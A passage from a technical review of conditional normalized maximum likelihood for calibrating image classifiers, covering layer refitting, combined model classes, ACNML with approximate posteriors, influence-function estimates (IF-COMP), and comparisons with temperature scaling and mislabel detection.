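The training fit's accuracy was within one percentage point of CNML's at every perturbation strength. CNML's log-loss was about half the training fit's for perturbations of 0.005 or more, but at the strongest perturbation both log-losses were worse than that of a uniform guess.

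In the last row, the regret is small but the loss is large. Of CNML's log-loss of 1.72, only 0.33 is Γ. The remaining 1.39 is the loss of the refitted model, which classified just 53% of the images correctly even though its training set included those images with their true labels. The restriction that kept Γ small on ordinary images also kept the refits from correcting the network on these. CNML was then confidently wrong, although its guarantee still held. Γ more than doubled between the first and last rows, but the histograms for clean and perturbed images overlapped much more than in the OOD experiment, with a divergence of 0.67.

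### How many layers to refit

Another experiment on CIFAR-10 varied the number of layers that the refits could change. The values of Γ and the standard deviations are from Bibas's thesis.

| Layers refitted | Accuracy | Mean log-loss | Standard deviation | Mean Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (training fit) | 92.0% | 0.203 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 92.1% | 0.173 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 7 (all) | 91.3% | 0.244 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

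Refitting all the layers gave the least variable log-loss but the highest mean, 20% above that of the training fit. The refitted models fit the true label slightly better than when only two layers were refitted, with a loss of about 0.01 compared with 0.03, but the regret Γ was 0.09 higher. As in the toy network, the class with no freedom has no regret but not the lowest loss.

Bibas concludes that the model class needs careful design. *Deep pNML* describes no separate validation set for choosing to refit two layers, so some of that setting's advantage may come from selecting it on the test results. The experiment also tests only in-distribution images. The best number of layers to refit could well be larger on OOD inputs, where the training fit makes more confident errors.

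### Combining several model classes

Fogel and Feder proposed a way to avoid committing to one class, which they call twice universality. Suppose there are m candidate classes, and let qᵢ be the CNML prediction for class i. The combined rule takes the highest probability that any class gives each label and normalizes again:

q(y|x) = maxᵢ qᵢ(y|x) / C, where C = Σ_y′ maxᵢ qᵢ(y′|x)

For any label, this prediction's log-loss is exactly log C higher than that of the best class. C is at most m, because the highest of m probabilities is at most their sum and each qᵢ sums to one over the labels, so the difference is at most log m. The regret relative to the refitted model from class i is at most Γᵢ + log C, where Γᵢ is the CNML regret for that class.

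Take two classes, one containing only the training fit and the other allowing some refitting. For some input, the training fit gives labels A and B probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, while CNML for the other class gives 0.6 and 0.4. The highest values are 0.99 and 0.4, so C is 1.39, and the combined prediction is 0.71 for A and 0.29 for B. In natural logarithms, the log-losses are:

| True label | Training fit | CNML with refitting | Combined |
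|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| B | 4.61 | 0.92 | 1.25 |

The combination is never the best of the three, but it is always within log 1.39 = 0.33 of the best. When the classes agree, C is close to one and the gap almost disappears. Fogel and Feder acknowledge that a gap of log m can be too large, but C, like Γ, can be computed before the label is known.

The combined prediction always gives the highest probability to the same label as the most confident class does. An overconfident class can therefore determine the top label, although the normalization reduces its confidence. Someone must also still choose which classes to include. Adding a very flexible class, whose CNML prediction is uniform, makes the combined prediction less confident on every input where another class is confident.

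On CIFAR-10, Bibas and colleagues combined the model classes with 0, 2 and 7 refitted layers. The combination had an accuracy of 92.0% and a mean log-loss of 0.168, compared with 0.173 for two refitted layers alone. This gain is very small, since two refitted layers alone had given a log-loss of 0.167 in the main experiment.

They also tried a small network with 10 hidden units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The combination had a log-loss of 0.081, against 0.085 for the best single class. Its accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 93.7% for the best single class and 93.0% for the training fit.

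## Replacing the training data with an approximate posterior

Direct refitting is slow mainly because every refit goes back through the training set. Amortized CNML (ACNML; Zhou and Levine, ICML 2021) goes through the training set only once. It summarizes the data in an approximate posterior, a probability distribution over the weights that is high where the weights fit the training data well. For a new input, ACNML refits the network to that one example, and the posterior keeps the weights close to values that fit the training data.

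### Why a posterior can stand in for the data

The derivation starts from CNMAP, in which each refit maximizes the sum of the new label's log-probability, the training log-likelihood and the log prior.

By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of θ is the training likelihood times the prior, divided by a number that doesn't depend on θ. The last two terms are therefore the log posterior plus a constant, and a constant makes no difference to which θ is best. So

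θ̂_y = argmax_θ [ log p_θ(y|x) + log p(θ | training data) ]

This step is exact, but it saves no work, because computing the exact posterior density still takes the whole training set. The saving comes from replacing it with a Gaussian q(θ) with mean μ and covariance V:

log q(θ) = −½ (θ − μ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (θ − μ) + constant

The Gaussian penalizes moving the weights away from μ, which is roughly their values after fitting the training data. Ideally, the penalty is steep in directions where a small change would spoil that fit, and shallow in directions that the data don't constrain.

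With a flat prior, ACNML would approximate plain CNML. But posteriors for deep networks usually include a prior that favours small weights, so ACNML approximates CNMAP instead, as Zhou points out in a footnote.

In linear regression with a flat prior, the approximation is exact. The posterior is a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, and refitting against it gives the same Γ = log(1 + h) as refitting with all the data. In other models, the error depends on how far the true log posterior is from a quadratic and how crude the covariance V is. V has to be somewhat crude in large models, because a full covariance matrix for a million weights has a trillion entries.

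### Refitting on a single example

The procedure is:

1. Run an approximate inference method on the training data once to obtain q(θ), then discard the data.
2. For a new input x and each label y, find the θ̂_y that maximizes log p_θ(y|x) + log q(θ).
3. Record p_θ̂_y(y|x) for each label and divide by the sum, as in CNML.

Zhou and Levine used three kinds of posterior. Bayes-by-backprop learns a separate mean and variance for each weight during training. SWAG-Diagonal fits a Gaussian, again with one variance per weight, to the weights the optimizer passes through. KFAC-Laplace centres a Gaussian on the trained network's weights and derives the covariance from an approximation to the curvature of the training loss.

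Each refit starts at μ and repeats the update

θ ← θ + ε V [ α ∇log p_θ(y|x) + ∇log q(θ) ]

where ε is the step size and α is a weight on the new example, explained below. Multiplying by V makes the steps large for weights that the posterior leaves uncertain and small for the others. It also simplifies the second term, because V∇log q(θ) is just μ − θ. Each step therefore pushes the weights towards the new label and pulls them a fraction ε of the way back to μ. There is only one example, so the random batches that made the direct refits fluctuate play no part.

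Zhou and Levine found that 5 steps of size 0.5 were often enough with SWAG-Diagonal, and 10 steps of size 0.25 with KFAC-Laplace. If the gradient stayed constant, the SWAG-Diagonal steps would cover 97% of the distance to the optimum, and the KFAC-Laplace steps would cover 94%.

In the toy network from the previous section, the spare weight a shifts the score at x without affecting any training example. A Gaussian posterior with variance v for this weight adds a penalty of a²/(2v), so the earlier rows with penalties of 0.5a² and 0.05a² correspond to ACNML with v = 1 and v = 10. With v = 10 and label 0, five steps of size 0.5 bring a to −3.72, while the optimum is −3.58, so the refit gives label 0 a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.64.

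The weight α is needed because SWAG's variances can be too large or too small by an unknown factor, since the spread of weights along the optimizer's path depends on the learning rate and the noise in the gradients. A larger α weakens the posterior relative to the new example and makes predictions less confident. Zhou and Levine tried values from 0.25 to 2 and kept the largest that didn't noticeably worsen accuracy or log-loss on validation data, which was 0.5 for one network and 1.5 for another. They mention that a more principled alternative is to choose the α that best reproduces real refits on a validation set.

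This choice makes ACNML about as cautious as it can be without hurting its performance on familiar data. It's a sensible engineering rule, but the strength of the restriction comes from tuning and not from the CNML principle.

### Refits and averages from the same posterior

Bayesian averaging can use exactly the same q(θ). It draws sets of weights at random from the posterior and averages their predictions, whereas ACNML searches the posterior separately for weights that favour each label. In the toy network, where the training fit gives class 1 a probability of 0.95, the results are:

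| Variance of the spare weight | Bayesian average, class 1 | ACNML, class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

In the last two rows, ACNML moves more than twice as far from the training fit as Bayesian averaging does. If the network's scores are linear in its weights and the posterior is narrow, the factor is exactly two, which agrees with Ollivier's result for exponential families. To that order of approximation, ACNML is the same as Bayesian averaging over a posterior with twice the variance.

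Averaging over a wider posterior might therefore have matched ACNML in the experiments below. But the equivalence fails for larger moves. Setting α to 0.5 cancels the factor of two, but with v = 10 ACNML would still give class 1 a probability of only 0.68, compared with 0.80 for the average. ACNML's search finds the few weights that make an unlikely label plausible, and those weights have little influence on an average.

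### What the error bounds cover

Zhou and Levine prove two bounds, adapting a theorem of Giordano and colleagues (2019). The bounds concern a simplified refit that takes one step from the training fit, using the exact curvature of the training loss. This is the influence-function estimate of the refit. If θ̃_y is the estimate and θ̂_y the true refit, then

‖θ̂_y − θ̃_y‖ ≤ 2A²Bδ²

A limits how flat the training loss can be in any direction, and B depends on the number of parameters and on how quickly the curvature changes. δ is the largest possible gradient or curvature of the new example's log-loss, divided by n + 2. Doubling the training set therefore cuts the error to about a quarter, if A and B stay the same.

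The second bound limits how much errors in the parameters can change the prediction. Suppose every refit is within distance r of the true one, and log p_θ(y|x) changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then the approximation's log-probability for any label is within 2Lr of CNML's. With L = 5 and r = 0.01, each probability is off by at most about 10%.

The proof requires the training loss to be smooth and to curve upwards in every direction throughout the permitted parameter region. Deep networks don't meet this condition because their loss isn't convex, and the toy network's loss has no curvature along its spare weight, so no finite A exists. B also grows with the number of parameters, and deep networks have millions of them. The proof assumes the exact curvature, while the experiments used one variance per weight or an approximate curvature matrix. Zhou and Levine acknowledge that the formal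 result doesn't necessarily hold for deep networks.

When n is large enough for the theorem to apply, a single new example barely changes the fit, so CNML stays close to the training fit. CNML is attractive for OOD inputs where adding one label changes the prediction a lot, but a local approximation is least reliable in those cases. A single Gaussian also describes only one minimum of the loss, and Zhou and Levine suggest combining approximations around several.

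### Results on rotated digits

Zhou and Levine first tested ACNML on MNIST, using a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units. They trained the network on upright digits, approximated the posterior with Bayes-by-backprop, and tested on digits rotated by increasing amounts. They compared ACNML with the single best-fitting network, with Bayesian averaging over the same posterior, and with direct refits that updated all the layers for five epochs per label.

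On strongly rotated digits, ACNML had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) and the best Brier score. On upright and slightly rotated digits, it was underconfident and had a worse ECE than the other methods. The network classifies nearly all of those digits correctly, so almost any reduction in confidence makes calibration worse. Accuracy was similar for all the methods at every rotation.

### Results on corrupted photographs

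The larger test used CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test photographs altered by 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. Zhou and Levine tested two standard image classifiers, VGG16 and a WideResNet. For each posterior, they compared ACNML with an average over 30 networks sampled from it. They also compared ACNML with dropout and an ensemble of separately trained networks.

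At the higher severities, ACNML had a much lower ECE than the Bayesian averages and the other baselines. Its Brier score, which is harder to improve by making every prediction less confident, was only slightly better. Accuracy was again about equal, except that the ensemble was slightly more accurate.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ECE results were mixed:

| Method | VGG16 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
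| Single network at the SWAG mean | 0.0430 | 0.0099 |
| The same network with temperature scaling | 0.0366 | 0.0080 |
| Bayesian average, SWAG-Diagonal | 0.0284 | 0.0042 |
| ACNML, SWAG-Diagonal | 0.0115 | 0.0122 |
| Bayesian average, KFAC-Laplace | 0.0097 | 0.0111 |
| ACNML, KFAC-Laplace | 0.0361 | – |
| Ensemble | 0.0148 | 0.0068 |

ACNML did better than averaging in one of the three comparisons that used the same posterior and network, and worse in the other two. With KFAC-Laplace on VGG16, its ECE was almost four times as high as with averaging. On the WideResNet, which was already well calibrated, ACNML was worse than the single network. The choice of posterior mattered as much as whether the method used refitting or averaging.

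### Time per prediction

Zhou and Levine timed single predictions, in seconds, on an Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card without processing inputs in parallel:

| Network | Ordinary prediction | ACNML | Direct refitting, per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 0.0001 | 0.08 | 13.8 |
| VGG16 | 0.0013 | 0.37 | 102 |
| WideResNet | 0.004 | 1.1 | 359 |

On VGG16, ACNML was about 280 times slower than ordinary prediction and about 280 times faster than even one epoch of direct refitting. At these speeds, 10,000 test images take 13 seconds with ordinary prediction, about an hour with ACNML, and 12 days with one epoch of direct refitting. Zhou and Levine couldn't run direct refits on CIFAR-10.

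ACNML's running time doesn't depend on the size of the training set, but it grows in proportion to the number of labels. With 1,000 labels, ACNML would need roughly 37 seconds per image on VGG16. Later timings by Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi fit this pattern. On a ResNet-18, ACNML took 0.23 seconds with ten labels and 2.3 seconds with a hundred.

### The approximation is looser than the data it replaces

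On MNIST, where direct refits were feasible, Zhou and Levine compared them with ACNML on 1,000 upright digits and 1,000 randomly rotated ones. ACNML's normalizer Z was larger than with direct refits for almost every upright digit, so the approximate posterior restricted the refits much less than the real training set did. On many digits where direct refitting was confident and correct, ACNML was less confident and had a higher log-loss. Z was also larger for most rotated digits, but by a smaller margin.

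ACNML nevertheless had better ECE, Brier score and log-loss than direct refitting on the rotated digits, though direct refitting also improved on the single network. Even the more cautious variant of direct refitting, which recorded the highest probability reached in the last epoch, did worse than ACNML on the strongest rotations. ACNML therefore outperformed direct refitting on these inputs because it departed from the procedure it was meant to approximate.

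Treating every weight as independent may explain part of the looseness. Take a linear regression with ten training examples, unit noise and two features, each with a mean square of 1, whose correlation is 0.9. The exact leverage is 0.11 at (1, 1), a typical combination of features, and 2.0 at (1, −1), an unusual one. The best Gaussian with independent weights, the kind Bayes-by-backprop looks for, gives a leverage of 0.2 at both, which is too loose for the typical input and far too tight for the unusual one. ACNML's normalizers were also furthest from the direct ones on familiar digits, but unlike in this example, they weren't too small on most rotated digits.

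Five epochs of direct refitting aren't exact CNML either. Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi (2024) came much closer in *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions*. They paired each of 60 test images, 20 each from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, with each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels. For each of the 600 pairs, they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on the full CIFAR-10 training set plus that pair. The network memorized the extra example every time and gave its label a probability near one, so CNML was uniform on every image, whether in-distribution or not.

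On a standard image classifier, full refitting is useless, a short direct refit is mildly cautious, and ACNML falls in between. This ordering is only tentative, because the comparison spans two networks and datasets. ACNML's good results are therefore weak evidence for exact CNML and better evidence for a refit with a well-chosen penalty strength.

Ng and colleagues also fine-tuned the network on the same 600 combinations, this time penalizing changes to its weights and to its predictions on the training data, and compared the resulting complexity with several estimates. ACNML's estimates correlated less well with it than those of their own method, IF-COMP, which uses influence functions. The comparison favours IF-COMP because they designed it to approximate that penalty. All the methods did considerably worse on the MNIST digits, which were the least familiar inputs for a network trained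 on photographs.

### Would a higher temperature do as well?

If the looseness of the approximation helped on OOD inputs, simply making predictions less confident might help just as much. The obvious way to do this is temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a constant. With two labels and a score of 3, a temperature of 2 halves the score and lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.82.

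A fixed temperature gives the same confidence to all inputs with the same scores. In the toy network, two inputs can both have a score of 3 but variances of 0.1 and 10. ACNML gives them confidences of 0.95 and 0.60, while a temperature of 2 gives both 0.82. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) notes that temperature scaling "cannot create discriminative signal where none exists". If ACNML lowers confidence mainly on inputs the network gets wrong, it should beat any fixed temperature.

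Zhou and Levine's experiments don't show how ACNML compares with temperature scaling on corrupted images, because they report temperature-scaling results only for clean ones. On clean images, ACNML with SWAG-Diagonal did better than temperature scaling on VGG16 and worse on the WideResNet. Ordinary temperature scaling, tuned on clean data, would be a weak baseline on corrupted images anyway, because it corrects only for the network's overconfidence on familiar ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, a temperature fitted on clear images left the average ECE under heavy cloud at 0.40 for models pretrained on satellite images. A fairer baseline would be a temperature tuned to be cautious under shift, since ACNML's α was tuned to be as cautious as clean data allowed.

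Ng and colleagues ran the closest test as part of the main independent evaluation of ACNML. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured ECE on CIFAR-10-C. For ACNML, they used a SWAG-Diagonal posterior with Zhou and Levine's recommended settings. They compared it with methods including IF-COMP, Bayesian averages, an ensemble of 30 networks, and a single network with a temperature of 1.5. IF-COMP had the lowest ECE at severities 3 to 5. Ng and colleagues call ACNML a strong baseline. ACNML was about as reliable as IF-COMP when its confidence was low, but less reliable when its confidence was high.

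IF-COMP applies a temperature first and then a CNML-style correction. At each temperature Ng and colleagues tried, adding the correction lowered the ECE at every severity, which suggests that the refits add something a temperature alone does not. However, the corrected predictions are also generally less confident, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of lowering confidence on the right inputs from that of lowering it overall. A comparison at equal average confidence would be more convincing. Ng and colleagues had also tuned IF-COMP on perturbed images, an advantage that ACNML lacked.

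Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, showed that a cautiously tuned temperature can work well. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, including new hospital scanners, different stains on tissue samples and wildlife cameras in new places. They fitted the temperature on the ordinary calibration set plus about a tenth as many unrelated pictures of textures. Across the tasks, this simple change did at least as well as a recent method built for calibration under shift. It often worsened calibration on familiar images, the same trade-off that ACNML makes on MNIST.

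Roschewitz and colleagues didn't test ACNML, but their method needs no refits and no posterior, and it adds almost no time to each prediction. Until someone compares the two directly, it's hard to justify making predictions hundreds of times slower with ACNML for calibration alone.

### Calibration under shift in 2025 and 2026

Calibration under distribution shift is still unsolved, and methods that improve it tend to worsen calibration on familiar inputs. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023) found that tuning on perturbed images worsened the calibration of three standard methods on ordinary ImageNet photographs. *Beyond Accuracy* replaced the final linear layer of models with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that tends to be less certain far from its data. This made the models less overconfident under shift but raised their expected calibration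 error (ECE) on clean data.

*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) reports that expected calibration error (ECE) on corrupted CIFAR-100 images rises with severity for every method tested. Ordinary temperature scaling often helps, but much less under severe noise. The paper's adaptive version had a lower average ECE at every severity than a competitor that used extra out-of-distribution images, so a method can improve on a fixed temperature without them.

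Ensembles remain among the most reliable options. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images, and that ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) did best. For these ensembles, temperature scaling of each member worked better than tuning with OOD images. *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared eight uncertainty methods, none based on CNML, on medical signals from wearable sensors and found that the best choice depended on the task and the metric.

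Zhou and Levine's networks were mostly overconfident, so extra caution could help. But Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three newer image classifiers were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older and less accurate model. As corruption increased, the newer models' accuracy fell faster than their confidence, which narrowed the gap between the two and lowered their ECE. Temperature scaling on clean images removed the initial underconfidence, so the falling accuracy no longer had this benefit. For one model, EVA, ECE at the highest corruption severity was 0.034 higher with scaling than without.

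For such a model, ACNML would probably worsen calibration on familiar images and might be unnecessary on moderately corrupted ones. But this depends on the pretraining data as well as the network. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned two of the newer models on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, ECE rose with the error rate, as it had in older networks.

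## Estimating the refit with influence functions

ACNML no longer needs the training set once it has its posterior, but it still has to search for new weights for every label. IF-COMP, the method of Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi, also avoids this search by using influence functions to estimate the result of each refit from a single gradient. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to measure how much one observation affects an estimate.

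### How an influence function works

Give the new example (x, y) an adjustable weight ε and minimize the average training loss plus ε times the new example's log-loss:

θ(ε) = argmin_θ [ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) + ε ℓ_y(θ) ], where ℓ_y(θ) = −log p_θ(y|x)

With ε = 0 the solution is the training fit θ̂. With ε = 1/n the new example counts as much as any training example, and the solution is the CNML refit θ̂_y. An influence function estimates the second from the first in three steps:

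1. At θ̂ the average training loss is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero. The new example adds a pull of ε∇ℓ_y.
2. Moving the parameters by a small amount Δ changes the gradient of the training loss from zero to GΔ, where the matrix G is the curvature of that loss.
3. The parameters settle where the two balance, so GΔ = −ε∇ℓ_y. With ε = 1/n this gives θ̂_y ≈ θ̂ − (1/n) G⁻¹∇ℓ_y.

(Ng and colleagues print the last formula with a plus sign, which appears to be a slip.)

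The shift lowers the new example's own log-loss by about S_y/n, where

S_y = ∇ℓ_yᵀ G⁻¹ ∇ℓ_y

This is the self-influence of (x, y). It is large when the new label pulls hard in directions where the training loss is flat.

For the coin with 8 ones and 2 zeros, the training fit puts the probability of a one at 0.8, where the curvature is 6.25. An extra zero has a gradient of 5, so the estimated shift is 5/(10 × 6.25) = 0.08, which raises the probability of a zero from 0.20 to 0.28. The exact refit gives 3/11, or about 0.27. The self-influence, which is the same quantity as Ollivier's sensitivity S_y, is 5 × 5/6.25 = 4 for a zero and 0.25 for a one.

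### From self-influence to Γ

If the log-probability of y rises by S_y/n, its probability rises by about the same proportion:

p_θ̂_y(y|x) ≈ p_θ̂(y|x) · (1 + S_y/n)

Adding this up over the labels gives Z. The first terms sum to one, and the second terms are an average of S_y, weighted by the training fit's own probabilities:

Z ≈ 1 + (1/n) Σ_y p_θ̂(y|x) S_y

When u is small, log(1 + u) is close to u, so Γ is approximately the expected self-influence of the input divided by n. For the coin, the expected self-influence is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1, so Γ ≈ 0.1. The exact value is 0.087.

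Linear regression provides a second check, since the self-influence of a label y there is nh(y − ŷ)²/σ², where h is the leverage. Under the training fit, (y − ŷ)² averages σ², so the expected self-influence is nh and the estimate of Γ is h. The exact value is log(1 + h). The estimate is close at h = 0.1 (0.100, compared with an exact 0.095) but much too high at h = 10 (10, compared with 2.40). This error doesn't change how inputs are ranked, because log(1 + h) increases with h.

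It does matter for the predicted probabilities. At h = 10, the true CNML prediction has a standard deviation of 11σ. Multiplying each density by 1 + S_y/n and normalizing gives only 1.7σ, and the standard deviation never exceeds about 1.73σ, however large h is. The multiplier grows with the square of the distance from ŷ, but the Gaussian density falls much faster. The estimate therefore understates CNML's uncertainty most on the most distant inputs.

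With discrete labels, it can fail in the opposite direction. In the toy network from earlier sections, the training fit gives class 1 a probability of 0.95, and a spare weight with posterior variance v can shift the score at x.

| Variance v of the spare weight | Class 1, with the refits computed exactly | Class 1, with influence estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.21 |

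In the last row, the estimated "probability" of class 0 after refitting is 4.35. A linear estimate of a probability can exceed one, so an influence estimate can push Γ above its limit of log k and even reverse the prediction.

### Which refit the estimate describes

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Deep networks satisfy neither condition. The curvature matrix of a deep network also often can't be inverted, as Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. Ng and colleagues cite evidence from Basu and colleagues that influence functions poorly predict the results of actually retraining deep networks.

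They also cite a finding by Bae and colleagues that influence functions do correlate well with a different kind of refit. It minimizes what they call the proximal Bregman objective:

−log p_θ(y|x) + Σᵢ KL(p_θ(·|xᵢ) ‖ p_θ̂(·|xᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²

The first term fits the new label. The second is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences that penalizes any change in the network's predictions on the training inputs. The third penalizes changes in the weights. The objective doesn't use the training labels, and both penalties are zero at θ̂ whether or not training had finished there, so the refit can't lower its objective by continuing the original training.

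This objective is therefore another restriction on the refits, like those discussed for direct refitting, with λ setting part of its strength.

A more recent argument, from *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025), does not require the loss to have a unique minimum. Training twice on the same data can produce different networks, so adding an example changes a distribution of possible results. The paper models the final weights as random draws concentrated on the low points of the loss. In the limit of low noise, shifting each draw by its influence function turns the old distribution into the new one, up to an error of order ε². This supports using influence functions to describe an average refit, but only for a small change, and adding a label that conflicts with everything the network has learned may not be a small change.

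### The temperature β

If the training fit gives a label a probability of 0.0001, its estimated probability after the refit is 0.0001 × (1 + S_y/n). S_y/n would have to be about 5,000 for that estimate to reach one half, so an overconfident network can keep the estimates for unlikely labels low. Ng and colleagues attribute this problem to the objective, which penalizes differences between the refit's predictions and the training fit's, and so allows little change when the training fit is nearly certain.

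Their remedy is to multiply the network's scores by a number β before turning them into probabilities. This is temperature scaling with a temperature of 1/β, but they apply it everywhere: to the new example's loss, the penalty and the curvature matrix. With two labels and β = 0.1, the probability of 0.0001 becomes 0.28, and an ordinary amount of self-influence can then make a difference. They call the result a Boltzmann influence function. (Kreer and colleagues' method shares the abbreviation BIF but has nothing to do with β.)

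Ng and colleagues tuned β, and the best values varied widely: 0.66 for calibration on CIFAR-10, 0.001 for detecting OOD inputs on CIFAR-10, 1 on CIFAR-100 and 2 on MNIST. They suspect that the very low value of 0.001 comes from the flat minima that batch normalization tends to produce.

At β = 0.001, two labels whose scores differ by 20 get almost equal probabilities, with a ratio of 1.02 to 1. The expected self-influence is then close to an unweighted average over all ten labels and hardly depends on the network's confidence. Instead, it measures how easily loosely constrained weights could shift the scores at x. That may be a good OOD score, but it is quite different from the regret of the classifier people would deploy.

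### A curvature matrix computed once

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have over 100 trillion entries. Ng and colleagues approximate it with EKFAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

The gradient for a weight in an ordinary layer is the activation coming into the layer times the gradient coming back from its output. If these two factors are treated as independent, two small matrices describe the whole layer: one for how the incoming activations vary together and one for the returning gradients. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, and the full matrix for those weights alone would have 69 billion entries. The two small matrices have about half a million between them. Ng and colleagues make a first pass through the training set to estimate these matrices and find their principal directions. In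 a second pass they measure λⱼ, the mean squared gradient of the training examples in each direction j. The self-influence of a new example is then

S_y = Σⱼ gⱼ² / (λⱼ + δ)

where gⱼ is its own gradient in direction j and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Leverage in linear regression has the same form, with the input's features in place of the gradient. An input scores high when it pulls on combinations of weights that the training examples rarely pulled on.

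The complete method has three steps:

1. Pass through the training data twice to estimate the curvature matrix.
2. For a new input, compute one gradient per label and from it the self-influence S_y, both at temperature 1/β.
3. Multiply each label's probability by 1 + αS_y/n and divide by the sum.

The weight α plays the same role as in ACNML. With α = 0, the result is the temperature-scaled network. Changing α requires no new gradients, whereas ACNML would have to repeat its search.

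Ng and colleagues timed the methods on a single graphics card, in seconds per input:

| Network and data | Gradient norm only | IF-COMP | ACNML | Speed-up over ACNML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0018 | 7 times |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.232 | 15 times |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.038 | 0.189 | 2.336 | 12 times |

ACNML ran out of memory on CIFAR-100 and had to process fewer images at a time, which may explain part of its slowness there. IF-COMP's time still grows in proportion to the number of labels. At the CIFAR-100 rate, an image with 1,000 possible labels would take about two seconds.

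### Comparison with actual refits

Ng and colleagues tested IF-COMP's estimate of Γ against the 600 penalized refits mentioned in the comparison with ACNML. These refits minimized the temperature-scaled proximal objective and covered 20 images each from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST. The estimate's correlation with the refitted value was 0.928 on CIFAR-10, about as high on CIFAR-100, and much weaker on MNIST, the most out-of-distribution set. On all three sets, IF-COMP still came closer to the refitted values than ACNML, ordinary self-influence or plain gradient norms.

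The reference value comes from a restricted refit, because exact CNML gave a uniform distribution on every image. The experiment therefore shows that the formula tracks the objective it was derived from on inputs that resemble the training data, but it can't show that this objective is the right one.

The sample is also only 20 images, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.928 is roughly 0.82 to 0.97. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it would be the same if every estimate were ten times too large. A scale error like that doesn't affect how inputs are ranked, but it does affect the computed probabilities, so α has to correct it.

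### Calibration on corrupted photographs

IF-COMP had the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10-C at severities 3 to 5, as described in the comparison with ACNML. At severity 2 only the ensemble of 30 networks did better, and at severity 1 all the methods had about the same ECE.

The best α increased with the severity of the corruption, and α = 0.3 gave the lowest ECE at severity 5. Accuracy hardly changed until α exceeded 0.5. Ng and colleagues chose α = 0.15, which gives the new example 15% of the weight it has in full CNML, where α = 1. They present α as a way to choose which images to be well calibrated on, but this means the user has to guess in advance how corrupted the inputs will be.

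### Finding wrong labels

IF-COMP can also search a training set for mislabelled examples. For an example with a known label y, CNML's log-loss is the refitted model's log-loss plus Γ. A network trained on that example has already been fitted to its label, so Ng and colleagues use the network's own log-loss in place of the refitted model's, and the self-influence estimate in place of Γ.

They corrupted the training labels in four ways: using one human annotator's labels, adding artificial noise that depends on the image, switching 30% of labels to a fixed similar class, and switching 60% to a random class. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for ranking wrong labels above right ones. TracIn is an older method that adds up gradients from checkpoints saved during training.

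| Data and type of noise | TracIn | Self-influence alone | IF-COMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, human | 90.5 | 95.4 | 96.9 |
| CIFAR-10, image-dependent | 49.1 | 55.8 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-10, similar class | 71.0 | 87.3 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 64.4 | 43.2 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100, human | 50.0 | 49.8 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-100, image-dependent | 50.3 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| CIFAR-100, similar class | 58.3 | 72.2 | 79.4 |
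| CIFAR-100, random | 58.0 | 58.4 | 95.2 |

Log-loss and Γ detect wrong labels at different stages of training. Early on, the network has not yet fit the wrong labels, so their log-loss is high. Later it memorizes them, and their log-loss falls while their Γ rises. On CIFAR-10 with human noise, the sum of the two remained a good detector throughout training. This depended on β, because Γ mirrored the log-loss at β = 1 and carried separate information only at high temperatures.

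On CIFAR-100, IF-COMP was no better than chance for human and image-dependent noise. The four other methods tested were also no better than chance, with scores between 49 and 51. Ng and colleagues don't explain this. Five different methods scoring so close to 50 might indicate a fault in the setup, such as noisy labels paired with the wrong images, and not only a hard problem. The good result for random noise on CIFAR-100 also needs some caution, because it used β = 1 and the comparison doesn't include log-loss by itself, which might have done nearly as well.

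Ng and colleagues also used IF-COMP to discard the training examples with the lowest complexity. This worked about as well as existing pruning methods. At the highest pruning levels on CIFAR-100, all of the methods did worse than discarding examples at random.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

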